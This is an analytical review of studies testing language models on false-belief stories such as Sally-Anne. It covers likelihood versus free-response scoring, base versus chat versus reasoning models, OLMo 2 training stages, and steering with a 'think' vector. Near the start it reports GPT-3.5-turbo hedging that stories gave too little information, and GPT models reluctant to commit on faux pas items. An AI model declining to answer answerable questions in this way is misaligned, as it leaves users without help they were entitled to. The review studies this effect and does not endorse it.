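GPT-3.5-turbo's starting score was low mainly because the model was cautious. It often replied that the story did not give enough information, which Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey counted as wrong. Davinci-2 tended to give wrong answers confidently. The researchers therefore decline to call Davinci-2 the better reasoner, and suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo was trained to be careful in a way that loses marks on short stories.

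Their marking rules separated very similar replies. One reply said it was unclear whether Sarah assumes the shoes are under her dress, and that it depends on whether her sister told her. They accepted this because it included the correct reasoning as one possibility. They rejected another reply that said only that it was unclear. Most of these borderline cases came from GPT-3.5-turbo, so a stricter or more lenient marker would have changed that model's score but barely affected the others.

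Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey tested whether the examples taught the models how to reason about beliefs. They took the stories that a model had mostly or always failed without help, four for GPT-4 and six for Davinci-3, and replaced the examples with others that involved no mental states. Some of these described a scene without people, and others asked about the consequences of an event. Accuracy still rose. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that part of the benefit came from getting the models to work through the story before answering.

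Davinci-2 was the only model trained without human feedback and the only one that did not improve when given examples. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey suggest that training with human feedback may enable a model to use the examples. If so, giving every model the same examples would not make the comparison fair, since only some models can use them. This remains a guess because only one model in the comparison lacked human feedback.

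### Scoring by likelihood

Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey read what the models wrote, which is free-response scoring. Likelihood scoring skips the writing. The researcher fixes two possible answers in advance and reads from the model's output how probable it makes each as the next word. Trott and colleagues summarise the result as log odds:

log odds = log P(first location) − log P(second location)

The first location is where the character put the object, and the second is where it ended up. In a false-belief story, the character should look in the first location, so a correct answer has positive log odds. In a true-belief control, the correct answer has negative log odds.

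In the Leiden version of Sally-Anne, Sally leaves her ball in the box and Anne moves it to the basket. A base model might be given "Sally will look for the ball in the" and assign a probability of 0.04 to "box" and 0.02 to "basket" (invented numbers). With natural logarithms, the log odds are −3.22 − (−3.91) = 0.69. The model passes because the right answer is twice as probable as the wrong one.

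The remaining 94% of the probability is spread over other words. If "garden" has the highest probability, at 0.10, a model that always writes its most probable word will answer "garden". If it picks words at random according to their probabilities, it will write "box" about 40 times in 1,000 and "basket" about 20 times. A grader reading its written answers would mark almost all of them wrong.

Suppose the chat version of this model gives "box" 0.60 and "basket" 0.30. Its log odds are also 0.69, so likelihood scoring shows no gap between the base and chat models. Free-response scoring shows a gap of 56 points, because the chat model writes "box" in 60% of random runs and the base model does so in 4%. In this invented case, post-training made the model more likely to name one of the two places but did not change its preference between them.

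Accuracy also depends only on the sign of the log odds, not their size. A model might have log odds of 0.69 when Sally misses the move and 0.20 when she sees it. The shift is in the right direction, but the model prefers "box" both times, perhaps only because "box" is a common word, so it scores 50%. Trott and colleagues therefore report both whether the log odds change with what the character saw and how often they have the correct sign.

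### Words, word pieces and synonyms

The invented example treated "box" and "basket" as single tokens, but many words consist of several. The probability of the whole word is then the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. If a model gives "cup" a probability of 0.05 and then "board" 0.80, "cupboard" has a probability of 0.04. Trott and colleagues equivalently add the logarithms of the token probabilities.

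Some researchers average the log probabilities of a word's pieces instead of multiplying the probabilities, because each extra piece can only lower the product. This choice can change the result. If "drawer" is a single token with a probability of 0.05 and "cupboard" is two pieces with a product of 0.04, "drawer" scores higher by the product. Averaging gives "cupboard" the equivalent of 0.20 per piece (the square root of 0.04), so it scores higher instead. The product is the better choice for testing which place the model would name, because the average doesn't measure how often the model would write the word.

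Word boundaries cause a smaller problem. In many models a token shows where a word begins but not where it ends, so the probability of "box" includes text that continues as "boxes" or "boxcar". Kouwenhoven and colleagues correct for this with a method by Pimentel and Meister, which essentially multiplies the probability of "box" by the chance that the word stops there. If that chance is 75% for "box" and 95% for "basket", the invented values of 0.04 and 0.02 become 0.030 and 0.019, and the log odds fall from 0.69 to 0.46. The model still prefers "box", but the correction could reverse a weaker preference.

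Synonyms are harder to correct for. Holtzman and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that different wordings of one answer compete for probability. In a story where the correct place is a cupboard and the wrong one is a fridge, a model might give "cupboard" 0.02, "cabinet" 0.03 and "fridge" 0.03. The model gives the right place more probability in total, 0.05 against 0.03, but a test that compares only "cupboard" with "fridge" marks it wrong.

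In Kosinski's data, one model wrote "bullets" where the key had "ammunition", and another "colorful, vibrant leaflets" for "leaflets". When GPT-4 had read only that a bag was filled with popcorn, it often completed the next sentence with "fresh" or "fluffy" before the noun. A rule that scores only the next word would give "popcorn" too little credit. Kosinski read the irregular answers himself and accepted about 1% of them. He counted the rest as wrong, including vague ones such as "valuable evidence" that were not clearly mistaken.

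This problem should affect false-belief stories about moved objects less than most tests, because the text names both places and a model can repeat those names. It matters more for open explanations, which no short list of fixed answers could cover.

### Reading out a preference and asking for a judgement

Likelihood scoring also doesn't require a model to report what it predicts. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) measured how much this matters for knowledge of language. One of their items begins "The archer released the". In the direct method, they compared the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" as the next word. In the other method, they gave the model the same fragment and asked which of the two words was more likely to come next.

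The six models that Hu and Levy tested did not give the same result both ways, as they would have if they could report their own predictions perfectly. The direct method generally did about as well or better, and the two methods tended to agree less when the prompt was less like plain next-word prediction. Five of the six models were clearly post-trained (three versions of Flan-T5, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), so the problem is not limited to base models. Hu and Levy conclude that failing such a prompt does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

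Their finding applies only in part to the Sally-Anne test. "Where will Sally look for the ball?" is about the story, so a model doesn't have to inspect its own predictions about which word is likely. But it still has to treat the question as a request and put the answer in a suitable form, and failing at either step can produce a wrong answer.

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) extends the concern to comparisons between models. If an unrelated demand lowers the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones, a harder format widens the gap between them even when they differ little in the ability being tested. The title refers to model size, but the same reasoning applies to a base model and its post-trained version of equal size, because a question format is likely to lower the base model's score more.

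Researchers can read a closed model's token probabilities only if its developer allows it. Hu and Levy left out the chat models behind ChatGPT because OpenAI did not offer access to their probabilities, and shortly before their paper was accepted, OpenAI also restricted access for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Kosinski worked around this by generating 1,000 completions and counting the answers. This works well when a model nearly always names one of the two places, but if their probabilities were 0.04 and 0.02, only about 60 completions would name either one. With open-weight models, anyone can run the model and read the probabilities directly.

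### Does likelihood match what a chat model writes?

A chat model may not give the answer that its probabilities favour. *My Answer is C* (2024) compares the two on multiple-choice questions. The usual shortcut is to take whichever option letter has the highest probability of being the first token of the reply. But a chat model may begin with "My", as in "My answer is C", or with a refusal, and then the letter probabilities at that position describe a reply that it was unlikely to give. The study found that this shortcut heavily misrepresented the written answers, and that it was more sensitive to the wording of the prompt and more biased towards particular options than they were.

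*Look at the Text* (2024) altered the questions to test how well both kinds of answer held up. The written answers were more robust. The two methods agreed for only one of the models tested, Mistral, and in that case they were about equally robust.

Neither result transfers directly to false-belief completions. When the sentence already reads "David thinks the wine is in the", the model can't begin with "My answer is", and it is unlikely to refuse to complete a story about wine. Comparing whole location words also differs from comparing option letters. *My Answer is C* examined only the first token, and calls for similar checks on methods that score complete answers. The warning applies most clearly when a chat model must name the place as the first word of its turn.

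### The case against treating likelihood as neutral

Likelihood scoring suits a matched pair because both models face the same text and the same two answers. Nobody has to judge a vague reply, and a base model that would have drifted off topic still gets a score. This method also avoids penalizing models for hedging. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al.) reports that the GPT models did poorly on faux pas because they were reluctant to commit to an answer, not because they failed to draw the inference. A forced choice between two fixed answers might have revealed that inference.

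Equal treatment can still produce an unfair test. Likelihood scoring can credit a base model with a preference that it would almost never show in its own output, as in the example of 0.04 against 0.02. That credit is justified if the aim is to find out what the model learned in pretraining, but not if the aim is to describe what it does with a story.

A plain completion also takes a chat model out of the format its developers last trained it on. This may suppress part of what post-training added, so a finding of no benefit from post-training may be due to the prompt format. Trott and colleagues tested their chat models inside the chat template to avoid this risk.

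Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey argue that a one-word answer can underrate any model that would do better with room to work through the story. The problem is greater for reasoning models because their extra training largely teaches them to use that room. Kouwenhoven and colleagues score base, chat and reasoning models alike by the probability of fixed completions, so a reasoning model must name the place at once, without writing out its usual steps. This isolates the effect of the extra training on the model's immediate predictions, but it can't show how well the model tracks beliefs when someone uses it as intended.

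Free-response scoring has the opposite bias, because the score depends on every skill needed to write a reply. A study can guard against both biases by reporting the total probability of the two fixed answers alongside the log odds, as well as what each model writes when it finishes the sentence freely. Probabilities of 0.04 and 0.02 give the same log odds as 0.60 and 0.30, but the totals are 6% and 90%, so readers can tell which model would actually name a place.

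## How large is the gap when both models are scored the same way?

In the largest comparison with identical prompts and scoring, post-training had no statistically significant effect on first-order false-belief performance. Trott and colleagues gave the same unfinished stories to 41 open-weight models, some base and some chat, and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the same two places. Larger models did better, and one base model scored at the top alongside its chat versions. But most of the analysis compares groups of models instead of matched pairs, so it can't rule out a real gain of a few points.

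### The 192 passages

The stories are a few years older than the comparison. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, wrote them from scratch so that they could not have been in the training data of OpenAI's GPT-3. In one of the 12 scenarios, Sean puts a book in a box, and Anna moves it to a basket. Sean then comes back into the room and wants to go on reading. Each scenario has 16 versions, because four features vary independently:

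- Sean is out of the room during the move (false belief) or watches it (the true-belief control).
- The final sentence names a mental state, as in "Sean thinks the book is in the" (an explicit cue), or only an action, as in "Sean goes to get the book from the" (an implicit cue).
- The story mentions either the box or the basket first.
- The story mentions either the box or the basket last.

The test has 192 passages (12 scenarios in 16 versions each), made up of 96 false-belief passages and 96 controls, and every passage mentions each place twice. A model that always picks the original place gets every false-belief passage right and every control wrong, for a score of 50%. A model that always picks the place mentioned last also scores 50%, so a model can reach that score without following anyone's beliefs. Each passage is scored separately, unlike in Kosinski's all-or-nothing scoring.

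The passages use only 12 plots, so a model that has trouble with one of them, perhaps because it strongly associates wine with fridges, can get several passages wrong. Trott and colleagues allow for this in their statistics by letting the effect of the character's knowledge vary from plot to plot.

The passages had been public for some time when researchers gave them to newer models, so those models may have already seen them. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the published training data of two model families, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, and did not find the scenarios there.

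### The adult baseline

For the 2022 study, Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each person read one passage and then, on a new page, typed the missing last word. Two more questions checked whether they knew where the object really was at the start and at the end. The team excluded 513 people who got either question wrong, 13 who were not native English speakers, and 17 whose missing word named neither location. Of the remaining 613, 82.7% answered correctly.

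Any claim that models fall short of adults depends on these exclusions. When the team kept everyone who had named one of the two places, regardless of their answers to the check questions, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below the best model scores on the same passages. Trott and colleagues consider the higher figure, after exclusions, a better estimate of how attentive adults perform, with good reason. Three quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither place, so many of these people probably hadn't read the story properly.

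The check questions also removed people who had read the story but misunderstood its facts, while the models' answers were not filtered this way. The GPT-3 model in the study answered both check questions correctly on 86% of the items, but its score covers all of them. Part of the gap between adults and models may therefore come from models misreading the facts of the story.

The human baseline is a group average. Each adult completed one passage and each model completed 192, so 82.7% means that about one adult in six missed the only item they saw. It doesn't show how many adults would do better than a given model on the full set.

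### A 13-point gap on GPT-3

The main analysis in 2022 used only text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Scored by log odds, it was right on 143 of 192 passages (74.5%). In an additional analysis, the team compared base and post-trained GPT-3 models of several sizes, scoring only the word to which each model gave the highest probability. The base model davinci was right on 116 passages (60.4%) and text-davinci-002 on 141 (73.4%).

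The 13-point difference between davinci and text-davinci-002 can't be attributed to post-training alone, because the models also differ in pretraining. The 2022 paper describes text-davinci-002 as a fine-tuned version of davinci, but OpenAI built it on the later code-davinci-002.

The scoring may have widened the gap further, because any word other than the correct place counted as wrong. Text-davinci-002 got only two fewer passages right when the team scored the word it generated instead of the log odds, but a base model's score could easily drop more.

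The 13-point gain at the largest size disappeared at the smallest. The post-trained version of ada, a model with about 350 million weights, had the lowest score of all, so ada's base version did at least as well. This is weak evidence that post-training hurt performance, since the smallest models did not beat chance in either version.

### Forty-one open-weight models

OpenAI has withdrawn these GPT-3 models and never disclosed their sizes, so for the 2026 study Trott and colleagues used models whose weights anyone can download. The 20 base models and 21 chat models came from five families: Gemma 2 (Google), Llama 3 (Meta), OLMo 2 (the Allen Institute for AI), Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) and Pythia (the research group EleutherAI). Every family includes both base and chat models except Pythia, which has only base models.

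In the main analysis, every model received the passage as plain text, without a chat template, ending in the unfinished sentence. Average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above the 50% a model would get by always answering the same way.

Trott and colleagues also tested whether each language model was sensitive to what the character knew. They fitted a statistical model to the log odds for all 192 passages, then fitted it again without the variable for whether the character had seen the move. If the second fit was clearly worse, the language model's predictions must have depended on that variable. After a correction for 41 tests, 14 language models (34%) passed, and the predictions of all 14 shifted in the right direction. Even these 14 were less sensitive to the character's knowledge than the adults were.

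OLMo 2 13B had the best accuracy, 74.5%, matching text-davinci-002 with less than a tenth of that model's estimated size. Its base and chat versions were all at the top of the ranking. They provide the clearest matched comparison in the study, and post-training made little or no difference to the total score.

Across the whole sample, the team predicted each model's accuracy from its number of weights, the number of tokens in its training text, and whether it had gone through post-training. Together these explained 44% of the variation in accuracy. Only the number of weights had a significant coefficient, with a model ten times as large scoring about eight points higher. However, OLMo 2 32B scored lower than the 13B model.

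A second regression examined how closely a model's log odds followed the adults' answers from item to item. As with accuracy, only model size was significant, and post-training had no detectable effect. The closest match was a chat version of OLMo 2 13B, whose log odds accounted for 26% of the variation in the adults' answers.

### Does "not significant" mean "no gain"?

A non-significant coefficient means the effect may be zero or may be too small for this sample to detect. Trott and colleagues give the size of the coefficient only for the number of weights, so readers cannot tell from their regression how large a gain from post-training would still fit the data.

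On average, the chat models scored higher than the base models, with a raw gap of roughly six points. The 21 chat models averaged 59.4% and all 41 models averaged 56.4%, so the 20 base models must have averaged about 53%.

Much of this gap could come from the Pythia models, which are only in the base group. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, gave the same passages to four Pythia models, and all four scored at chance, whatever their size. If eight of the 20 base models were Pythia models scoring 50%, the other twelve would average about 55%, and leaving Pythia out would shrink the gap to four points. With ten Pythia models, it would shrink to three. Even this smaller gap doesn't measure the difference between base models and their own chat versions, because the two groups also differ in their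 mix of sizes and families.

The regression is meant to correct for such differences, but the Pythia models make this difficult. They were trained on about 300 billion tokens, while the OLMo 2 models that Rivière and colleagues tested were trained on roughly four to five trillion. The Pythia models also had no post-training, so when they score badly, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the small amount of training text or the lack of post-training. This makes both coefficients less certain.

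This regression can miss a factor that matters. It found no significant effect for the number of training tokens either, but when Rivière and colleagues followed Pythia and OLMo 2 models through pretraining, they found that tokens did matter in combination with size. Large models improved only if they had also seen a great deal of text, and the smallest OLMo 2 model, with one billion weights, gained little from its four trillion tokens. A regression that gives each factor a single, separate effect is poorly suited to finding such a combination, and the same would be true if post-training helped only the larger models.

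A modest gain could easily go unnoticed. As an invented example, suppose that post-training adds 3 points on average, and that scores for models of the same size otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 6 points. A comparison of 20 base models with 21 chat models would then have a standard error of about 1.9 points and would find a significant difference only about a third of the time. If a researcher instead compared ten chat models, each with its own base model, and the gain varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error would fall below one point and the researcher would detect the gain about four times in five.

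Of the 41 models, 27 showed no reliable sensitivity to the character's knowledge. If neither model in a pair answers according to the character's belief, the difference between their scores is mostly noise. Including many such pairs pulls the average difference towards zero, even if post-training helps the models that can do the task.

A small positive effect is therefore compatible with these results. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found one on the same 192 passages with a different sample of 17 models.

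Subtracting each base model's score from the score of the chat model made from it would settle much of this question. Trott and colleagues published the study in July 2026, in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual conference. They plot the individual scores on a graph but don't list them by pair, and they promise the data and code on GitHub.

### Does it help to ask the chat models a question?

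Trott and colleagues accept that plain completions might be unfair to chat models, so in a follow-up they presented the same passages to the 21 chat models as questions. They used each model's own chat template and supplied the start of the answer.

The chat models' accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62% with the chat template. The increase was small but statistically significant, because comparing each chat model with itself removes the differences between models that add noise to the main regression. The best models did not improve, and the highest score in either format came from a completion. The missing template therefore can't explain why the strongest chat models didn't score clearly higher than the base models.

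The results fill three of the four cells needed for a full comparison:

| | Completion prompt | Question prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Base models** | About 53% | Not tested |
| **Chat models** | 59.4% | 62% |

If each kind of model were tested in its preferred format, chat models would score 62% on questions and base models 53% on completions, a gap of about nine points. The base-model figure is calculated from the group averages, so it includes Pythia. Asking the chat models questions instead of giving them completions accounts for 2.6 points of the gap. The other six or so are the raw difference on completions, which reflects both post-training and other differences between the groups.

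The empty cell, the base models' score on questions, is needed to measure how much post-training helps in that format. If base models scored 50% on questions, the raw gap would be 12 points, twice the gap on completions, which would suggest that post-training mainly helps models deal with the question format. If they scored 56%, the gap would be six points, the same as on completions, which would suggest that the format has little to do with the gap.

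The experiment would be easy to run. The question format already supplies the opening of the answer, "David thinks the wine is in the", so a base model would only have to complete the sentence, not recognize that an answer is expected. It could process the story, question and opening as ordinary text, without a chat template's special tokens. Base models might lose little accuracy under these conditions, although the extra question could still distract the weaker ones. The test would not show how well they answer a question when the opening is not supplied.

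### Three larger pairs

Trott and colleagues ran seven larger models through a service hosted by Hugging Face. They tested both the base and chat versions of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, but only the chat version of Qwen 2.5 72B. They used the same passages, completion prompts and scoring as before.

All seven were sensitive to the character's knowledge, so these pairs don't include models that can't do the task at all. The models' accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%. The paper reports only these two extremes, but both belong to chat models whose base versions were also in the sample, so we can infer something about two of the pairs.

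The chat version of Mixtral had the lowest score of the seven, so post-training did not raise its accuracy on these completions above the base version's. The chat version of Llama 3 70B had the highest score, so post-training did not lower its accuracy. The highest and lowest scores were 15.6 points apart, so the base and chat versions of either model can differ by at most that much.

Even large models that can do the task show no sign of a uniform gain. Mixtral's scores stayed the same or fell, while Llama's stayed the same or rose. Averaging such pairs could produce a coefficient near zero even though post-training had changed both models considerably. Differences in developers' post-training recipes may be one reason the results differ, but two pairs are too few to test this.

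None of the seven overtook OLMo 2 13B, although most of them were more than five times its size.

### One model, stage by stage

OLMo 2's developers released the model at many points in its training, so Rivière and colleagues could test its 1B, 7B and 13B versions on the 192 passages at the end of pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimisation, and in the final chat form. They used the same prompts and scoring throughout, and the base and chat versions at each size are a matched pair.

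The 13B model's accuracy on passages with an explicit cue hardly changed from stage to stage. Its accuracy improved markedly on false-belief passages with an implicit cue, where the story says only that the character goes to get the object. The model had plenty of room to improve on these passages because it was only slightly above chance late in pretraining. Rivière and colleagues graph the results for each stage and have posted their data on GitHub and the Open Science Framework, so other researchers can calculate the exact differences.

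A marked improvement of this kind can barely change the overall score. The passages fall into four sets of 48, based on whether the belief is false or true and whether the cue is explicit or implicit. If post-training raised accuracy by 20 points on one set and left the other three unchanged, the overall score would rise by only five points. If accuracy also fell by 20 points on another set, the overall score would not change. The base and chat versions of OLMo 2 13B can therefore rank close together at the top while answering many of the passages differently.

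## Does post-training improve belief tracking or shift the answers?

Post-training can raise a model's false-belief score without making it better at tracking beliefs. A model that always names the first location, where the character put the object, scores 100% on false-belief passages and 0% on the true-belief controls. Any training that makes a model more likely to name the first location will therefore look like progress to a researcher who tests only false beliefs.

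### Tracking and preference

Suppose a model answers a share f of the false-belief passages correctly and a share t of the controls. It then names the first location in a share f of the false-belief passages and in a share 1 − t of the controls. The difference between these shares measures how much its answers depend on what the character saw:

tracking = f − (1 − t) = f + t − 1

The value is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that ignores what the character saw. The average of the two shares instead measures the model's general preference for the first location.

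In an invented example, a base model scores 60% on both false-belief and control passages, for a tracking value of 0.20. If its chat version scores 80% on false beliefs and 40% on the controls, tracking is still 0.20, and post-training has only made the model choose the first location more often. If the chat version instead scores 70% on both, tracking has doubled to 0.40. The first chat version would seem to have improved more if only the false-belief scores were compared.

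### The coefficients for post-training

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested both kinds of passage on models from six families, with 270 million to 70 billion weights. The paper reports 17 models but lists 18 sizes. Every size has a base and a chat version, and the OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models also have reasoning versions. The team used plain completions and likelihood scoring for every version.

They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log odds of a correct answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of answering correctly. These log odds differ from the ones used to score a single passage, which compare the two places. The predictors were the model's size, its version (base, chat or reasoning), the character's belief, the wording of the last sentence, and the interactions among them. The regression also gave each model family its own baseline.

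The coefficient was 0.33 for chat models (95% credible interval 0.07 to 0.57) and 0.74 for reasoning models (95% credible interval 0.10 to 1.39). Given the data and the regression's assumptions, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true coefficient.

A coefficient of 0.33 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.33, or 1.39. If a base model is right half the time, its chat version would be right 58% of the time, with an interval from 52% to 64%. If the base model is right 90% of the time, the same coefficient adds less than three percentage points. For a reasoning model that starts from 50%, the estimate is 68%, with an interval from 52% to 80%.

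These gains are probably narrower than the overall gains Kouwenhoven and colleagues describe. In a regression with interactions, the coefficient for one factor applies when the other factors are at their baseline. The paper doesn't state the baseline, but the numbers match its description of the results if the baseline is a false-belief passage with an explicit cue ("Sean thinks the book is in the"), given to a model of average size. If so, 0.33 is the gain on one of four kinds of passage.

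### How the wording reverses the difficulty

For a base model, the implicit cue ("Sean goes to get the book from the") makes false-belief questions harder and true-belief controls easier than the explicit cue does. Switching from the explicit cue to the implicit one lowers the log odds of a correct answer by 1.11 on false beliefs. On the controls, the switch raises the log odds by 0.96, which is the sum of the same −1.11 change and an interaction of +2.07.

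In this crossover, the word "thinks" moves the model's answers towards the first location, which is correct when the belief is false and wrong when it is true.

Post-training changes how much the wording matters. On implicit false beliefs, chat models have an extra coefficient of 0.37 (interval 0.02 to 0.72), which raises their gain from 0.33 to 0.70. Reasoning models have an extra coefficient of −1.09 (−1.93 to −0.24), which turns their gain of 0.74 into a loss of 0.35. The table applies these coefficients to a hypothetical base model that scores 70% on false beliefs with an explicit cue.

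| Version | False belief, explicit cue | False belief, implicit cue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 70% | 43% | 27 points |
| Chat | 76% | 61% | 15 points |
| Reasoning | 83% | 35% | 48 points |

Instruction tuning reduces the effect of the wording, while reasoning training increases it. Reasoning models also have a coefficient of −0.93 on true beliefs (−1.73 to −0.11), so they do slightly worse than base models on controls with an explicit cue. They score higher on one kind of passage but have lower estimates on two others. The paper reports no similar drop for chat models, so part of their gain may come from better belief tracking.

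The evidence on reasoning models is thin, because it comes from only two families and the models could not write out their usual steps.

### Why did the larger sample show no effect?

Trott and colleagues tested 41 models on the same passages and found no significant effect of post-training. Their regression used one average score per model, so it had 41 data points. Kouwenhoven and colleagues used the individual answers, which would give 7,680 data points if 18 base, 18 chat and 4 reasoning versions each answered 192 passages.

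The two regressions also measured different things. The averages in the larger study cover all four kinds of passage, whereas the coefficient of 0.33 covers only explicit false beliefs. The smaller sample contained a base model for every chat model, and its regression compared models within families. The results are compatible if post-training has a small positive effect that is clearest on false beliefs.

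However, the additional data points add less information than independent ones would, because every model answered passages based on the same 12 plots. The regression adjusts for model family but not for plot, which usually makes intervals too narrow. The intervals for the two chat-model effects have lower limits of 0.07 and 0.02, so they might include zero if the regression also adjusted for plot.

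### Four OLMo 2 models at the end of pretraining

The crossover is present before post-training. The table gives accuracy for four sizes of OLMo 2 at the last pretraining checkpoint. Each false-belief and true-belief figure is based on 48 passages, and the averages are calculated from those figures.

| Size | Explicit: false belief | Explicit: true belief | Explicit: average | Implicit: false belief | Implicit: true belief | Implicit: average |
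|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 29.2% | 75.0% | 52.1% | 25.0% | 77.1% | 51.0% |
| 7B | 56.2% | 68.8% | 62.5% | 4.2% | 100% | 52.1% |
| 13B | 93.8% | 18.8% | 56.3% | 54.2% | 89.6% | 71.9% |
| 32B | 97.9% | 35.4% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 75.0% | 79.2% |

With the explicit cue "thinks", the 13B model gets 93.8% of the false-belief passages right, more than the adults' average of 82.7% on the full set. But it gets only 18.8% of the controls right, for an average of 56.3%. It answers with the first location in 84 of the 96 passages that contain the cue, whether or not the character saw the move.

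With an implicit cue, the model's false-belief score falls to 54.2%, little better than guessing, but its score on the controls rises to 89.6% and the average rises to 71.9%. The tracking value is 0.44 with the implicit cue and 0.13 with the explicit one. The model therefore tracks beliefs less well with the explicit cue, even though that cue produces the higher false-belief score.

The 7B model shows the opposite preference when the cue is implicit. It names the first location in only 2 of 96 passages, so it scores perfectly on true beliefs and near zero on false ones.

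In the paper's table, naming the mental state improves false-belief performance at every model size. The paper contradicts this in one sentence, but the rest of it agrees with the table.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that larger models do better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. In these four models, though, the gain on false beliefs is larger than the loss on true ones. Average accuracy over all 192 passages rises with model size, from 52% to 57%, 64% and 73%, so tracking improves even as the preference changes.

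The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because Trott and colleagues got different ones. They scored OLMo 2 13B at 74.5% and the 32B model lower, while in this table the 13B model scores 64% and the 32B model scores higher. The last pretraining checkpoint differs from the finished base model, which also goes through a short middle stage of training on specialised data. The two teams also calculated word probabilities differently. Either difference could change an answer when the two places are almost equally probable.

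### When does the pattern appear?

Kouwenhoven and colleagues sampled 50 checkpoints from each model's pretraining. They compared accuracy on false-belief tests with accuracy on BLiMP, a test of 67 grammatical phenomena. OLMo 2 passed 80% on BLiMP long before it did better than chance on false beliefs.

According to the paper, false beliefs took about 25 times as long as grammar, but the percentages given with that claim (0.05% and 12.5% of the training tokens) differ by a factor of 250. The token counts in its appendix for the 7B model, 25 billion and 300 billion, differ by a factor of 12. Grammar came first by all three figures. Grammar scores also stayed stable once reached, whereas false-belief scores kept fluctuating.

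In a June 2026 study, Rivière and colleagues found that the effect of "thinks" appeared late in the 13B model's pretraining. Averaged over the checkpoints they tested, the model scored 50% on true beliefs with an explicit cue and 30% on false beliefs with an implicit one. Near the end of the first and longest part of pretraining, accuracy suddenly fell in the first condition and suddenly rose in the second.

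Naming the first location more often would produce both changes, since that location is wrong in the easy case and right in the hard one. The changes are harder to explain as changes in ability, because the model seems to have lost the ability to handle an easy case while gaining a harder one. At least part of this late improvement on false beliefs is therefore probably a shift in preference toward the first location.

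The same study also tested whether the models could follow the facts of the stories by adding unfinished sentences to the passages, such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the" and "The person who moved the shovel to the van was". OLMo 2 13B generally learned to complete these correctly before it improved on false beliefs. This order makes sense because tracking a belief about an object requires knowing what happened to the object.

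But the model consistently failed to identify who had put the object in its first location. It preferred the name of the character who moved it later, even when the two questions used the same verb. This failure is strange for a model that tracks beliefs, because the false-belief test asks about the belief of the character who first put the object away.

### What does each stage of post-training change?

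Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 after each stage of post-training. The smaller models improved somewhat on false-belief tests, mainly after fine-tuning and preference training. The 32B model, which started close to the maximum score, changed least. They attribute no further gain to reinforcement learning.

On true beliefs, post-training had little effect at most sizes, with two exceptions. The 32B model lost a lot of accuracy on the controls, and the 1B model lost accuracy on those with an implicit cue. These results are only on a graph, without exact figures, but the directions are enough to separate three cases:

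- In the 13B model, the marked gain that Rivière and colleagues found on implicit false beliefs came with little change on the controls. This is better tracking.
- In the 1B model, the false-belief score rose a little and the score on implicit controls fell. This looks like a shift towards the first location in a model that could barely do the task.
- In the 32B model, true beliefs became less accurate and false beliefs hardly changed. Tracking got worse.

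Despite the 13B model's improvement, its accuracy hardly changed in its worst case, true-belief passages with the explicit cue "thinks". The chat version still got most of these wrong.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the 32B model is large enough to have learned the general plot of a false-belief test, even though they found none of these stories in its training data. If the model answers from that pattern, it may ignore anything that doesn't fit. This would explain why post-training did not improve its score on the controls. It is less clear why the score fell, unless post-training strengthened the pattern.

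### Steering a model with "think"

The comparisons so far show that the wording and the answers change together. To test whether the model's internal response to the wording causes the answers to change, Kouwenhoven and colleagues altered that response directly in the 7B chat model, which is very sensitive to the cue.

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers. The team recorded these numbers at the last token of paired passages that differed only in the cue. They subtracted the numbers for the implicit version from those for the explicit one and called the result a "think" vector. While the model processed a new passage, they either added this vector to its numbers or subtracted it. They tested each plot with a vector built from the other 11, so the vector could not carry information about the story being tested.

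Steering worked best in layers 10 to 12, where it had these effects:

| Passage | Adding the vector | Subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, implicit cue | More accurate | Less accurate |
| True belief, implicit cue | Less accurate | More accurate |
| False belief, explicit cue | Less accurate | Less accurate |
| True belief, explicit cue | Little effect | More accurate |

The vector mostly raises accuracy on one kind of belief while lowering it on the other, as a shift towards the first location would. Better tracking would raise accuracy on both. The exception is when the vector is added to false-belief passages that already contain "thinks". The team suggests that the addition is redundant there and may disrupt the model.

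The vector may not represent thinking itself, because "thinks the book is in the" and "goes to get the book from the" also differ in their preposition and sentence structure, and the vector includes all of those differences. The test covered one model and two verb phrases. It supports the claim that this internal difference can change the answers, but not the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that it is the cause of the model's behaviour on the test.

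Other researchers have looked for beliefs inside models by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which such classifiers could identify both the character's belief and the true state of the world in two models with 7 billion parameters. The paper also reports evidence that these representations become more reliable with size and instruction tuning, which suggests that post-training does more than shift answers. But irrelevant changes to the prompt altered the representations of other people's beliefs, and a classifier can find information that the model never uses in its answers.

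### Why might "thinks" suggest a mistake?

People show this bias too. Trott and colleagues reanalyzed the answers of their 613 adults and found that the word "thinks" multiplied the odds of naming the first location by about 2.8 (a coefficient of 1.02). The median coefficient across the 41 models was almost the same, at 1.08, although the models were less sensitive than the adults to what the character had seen.

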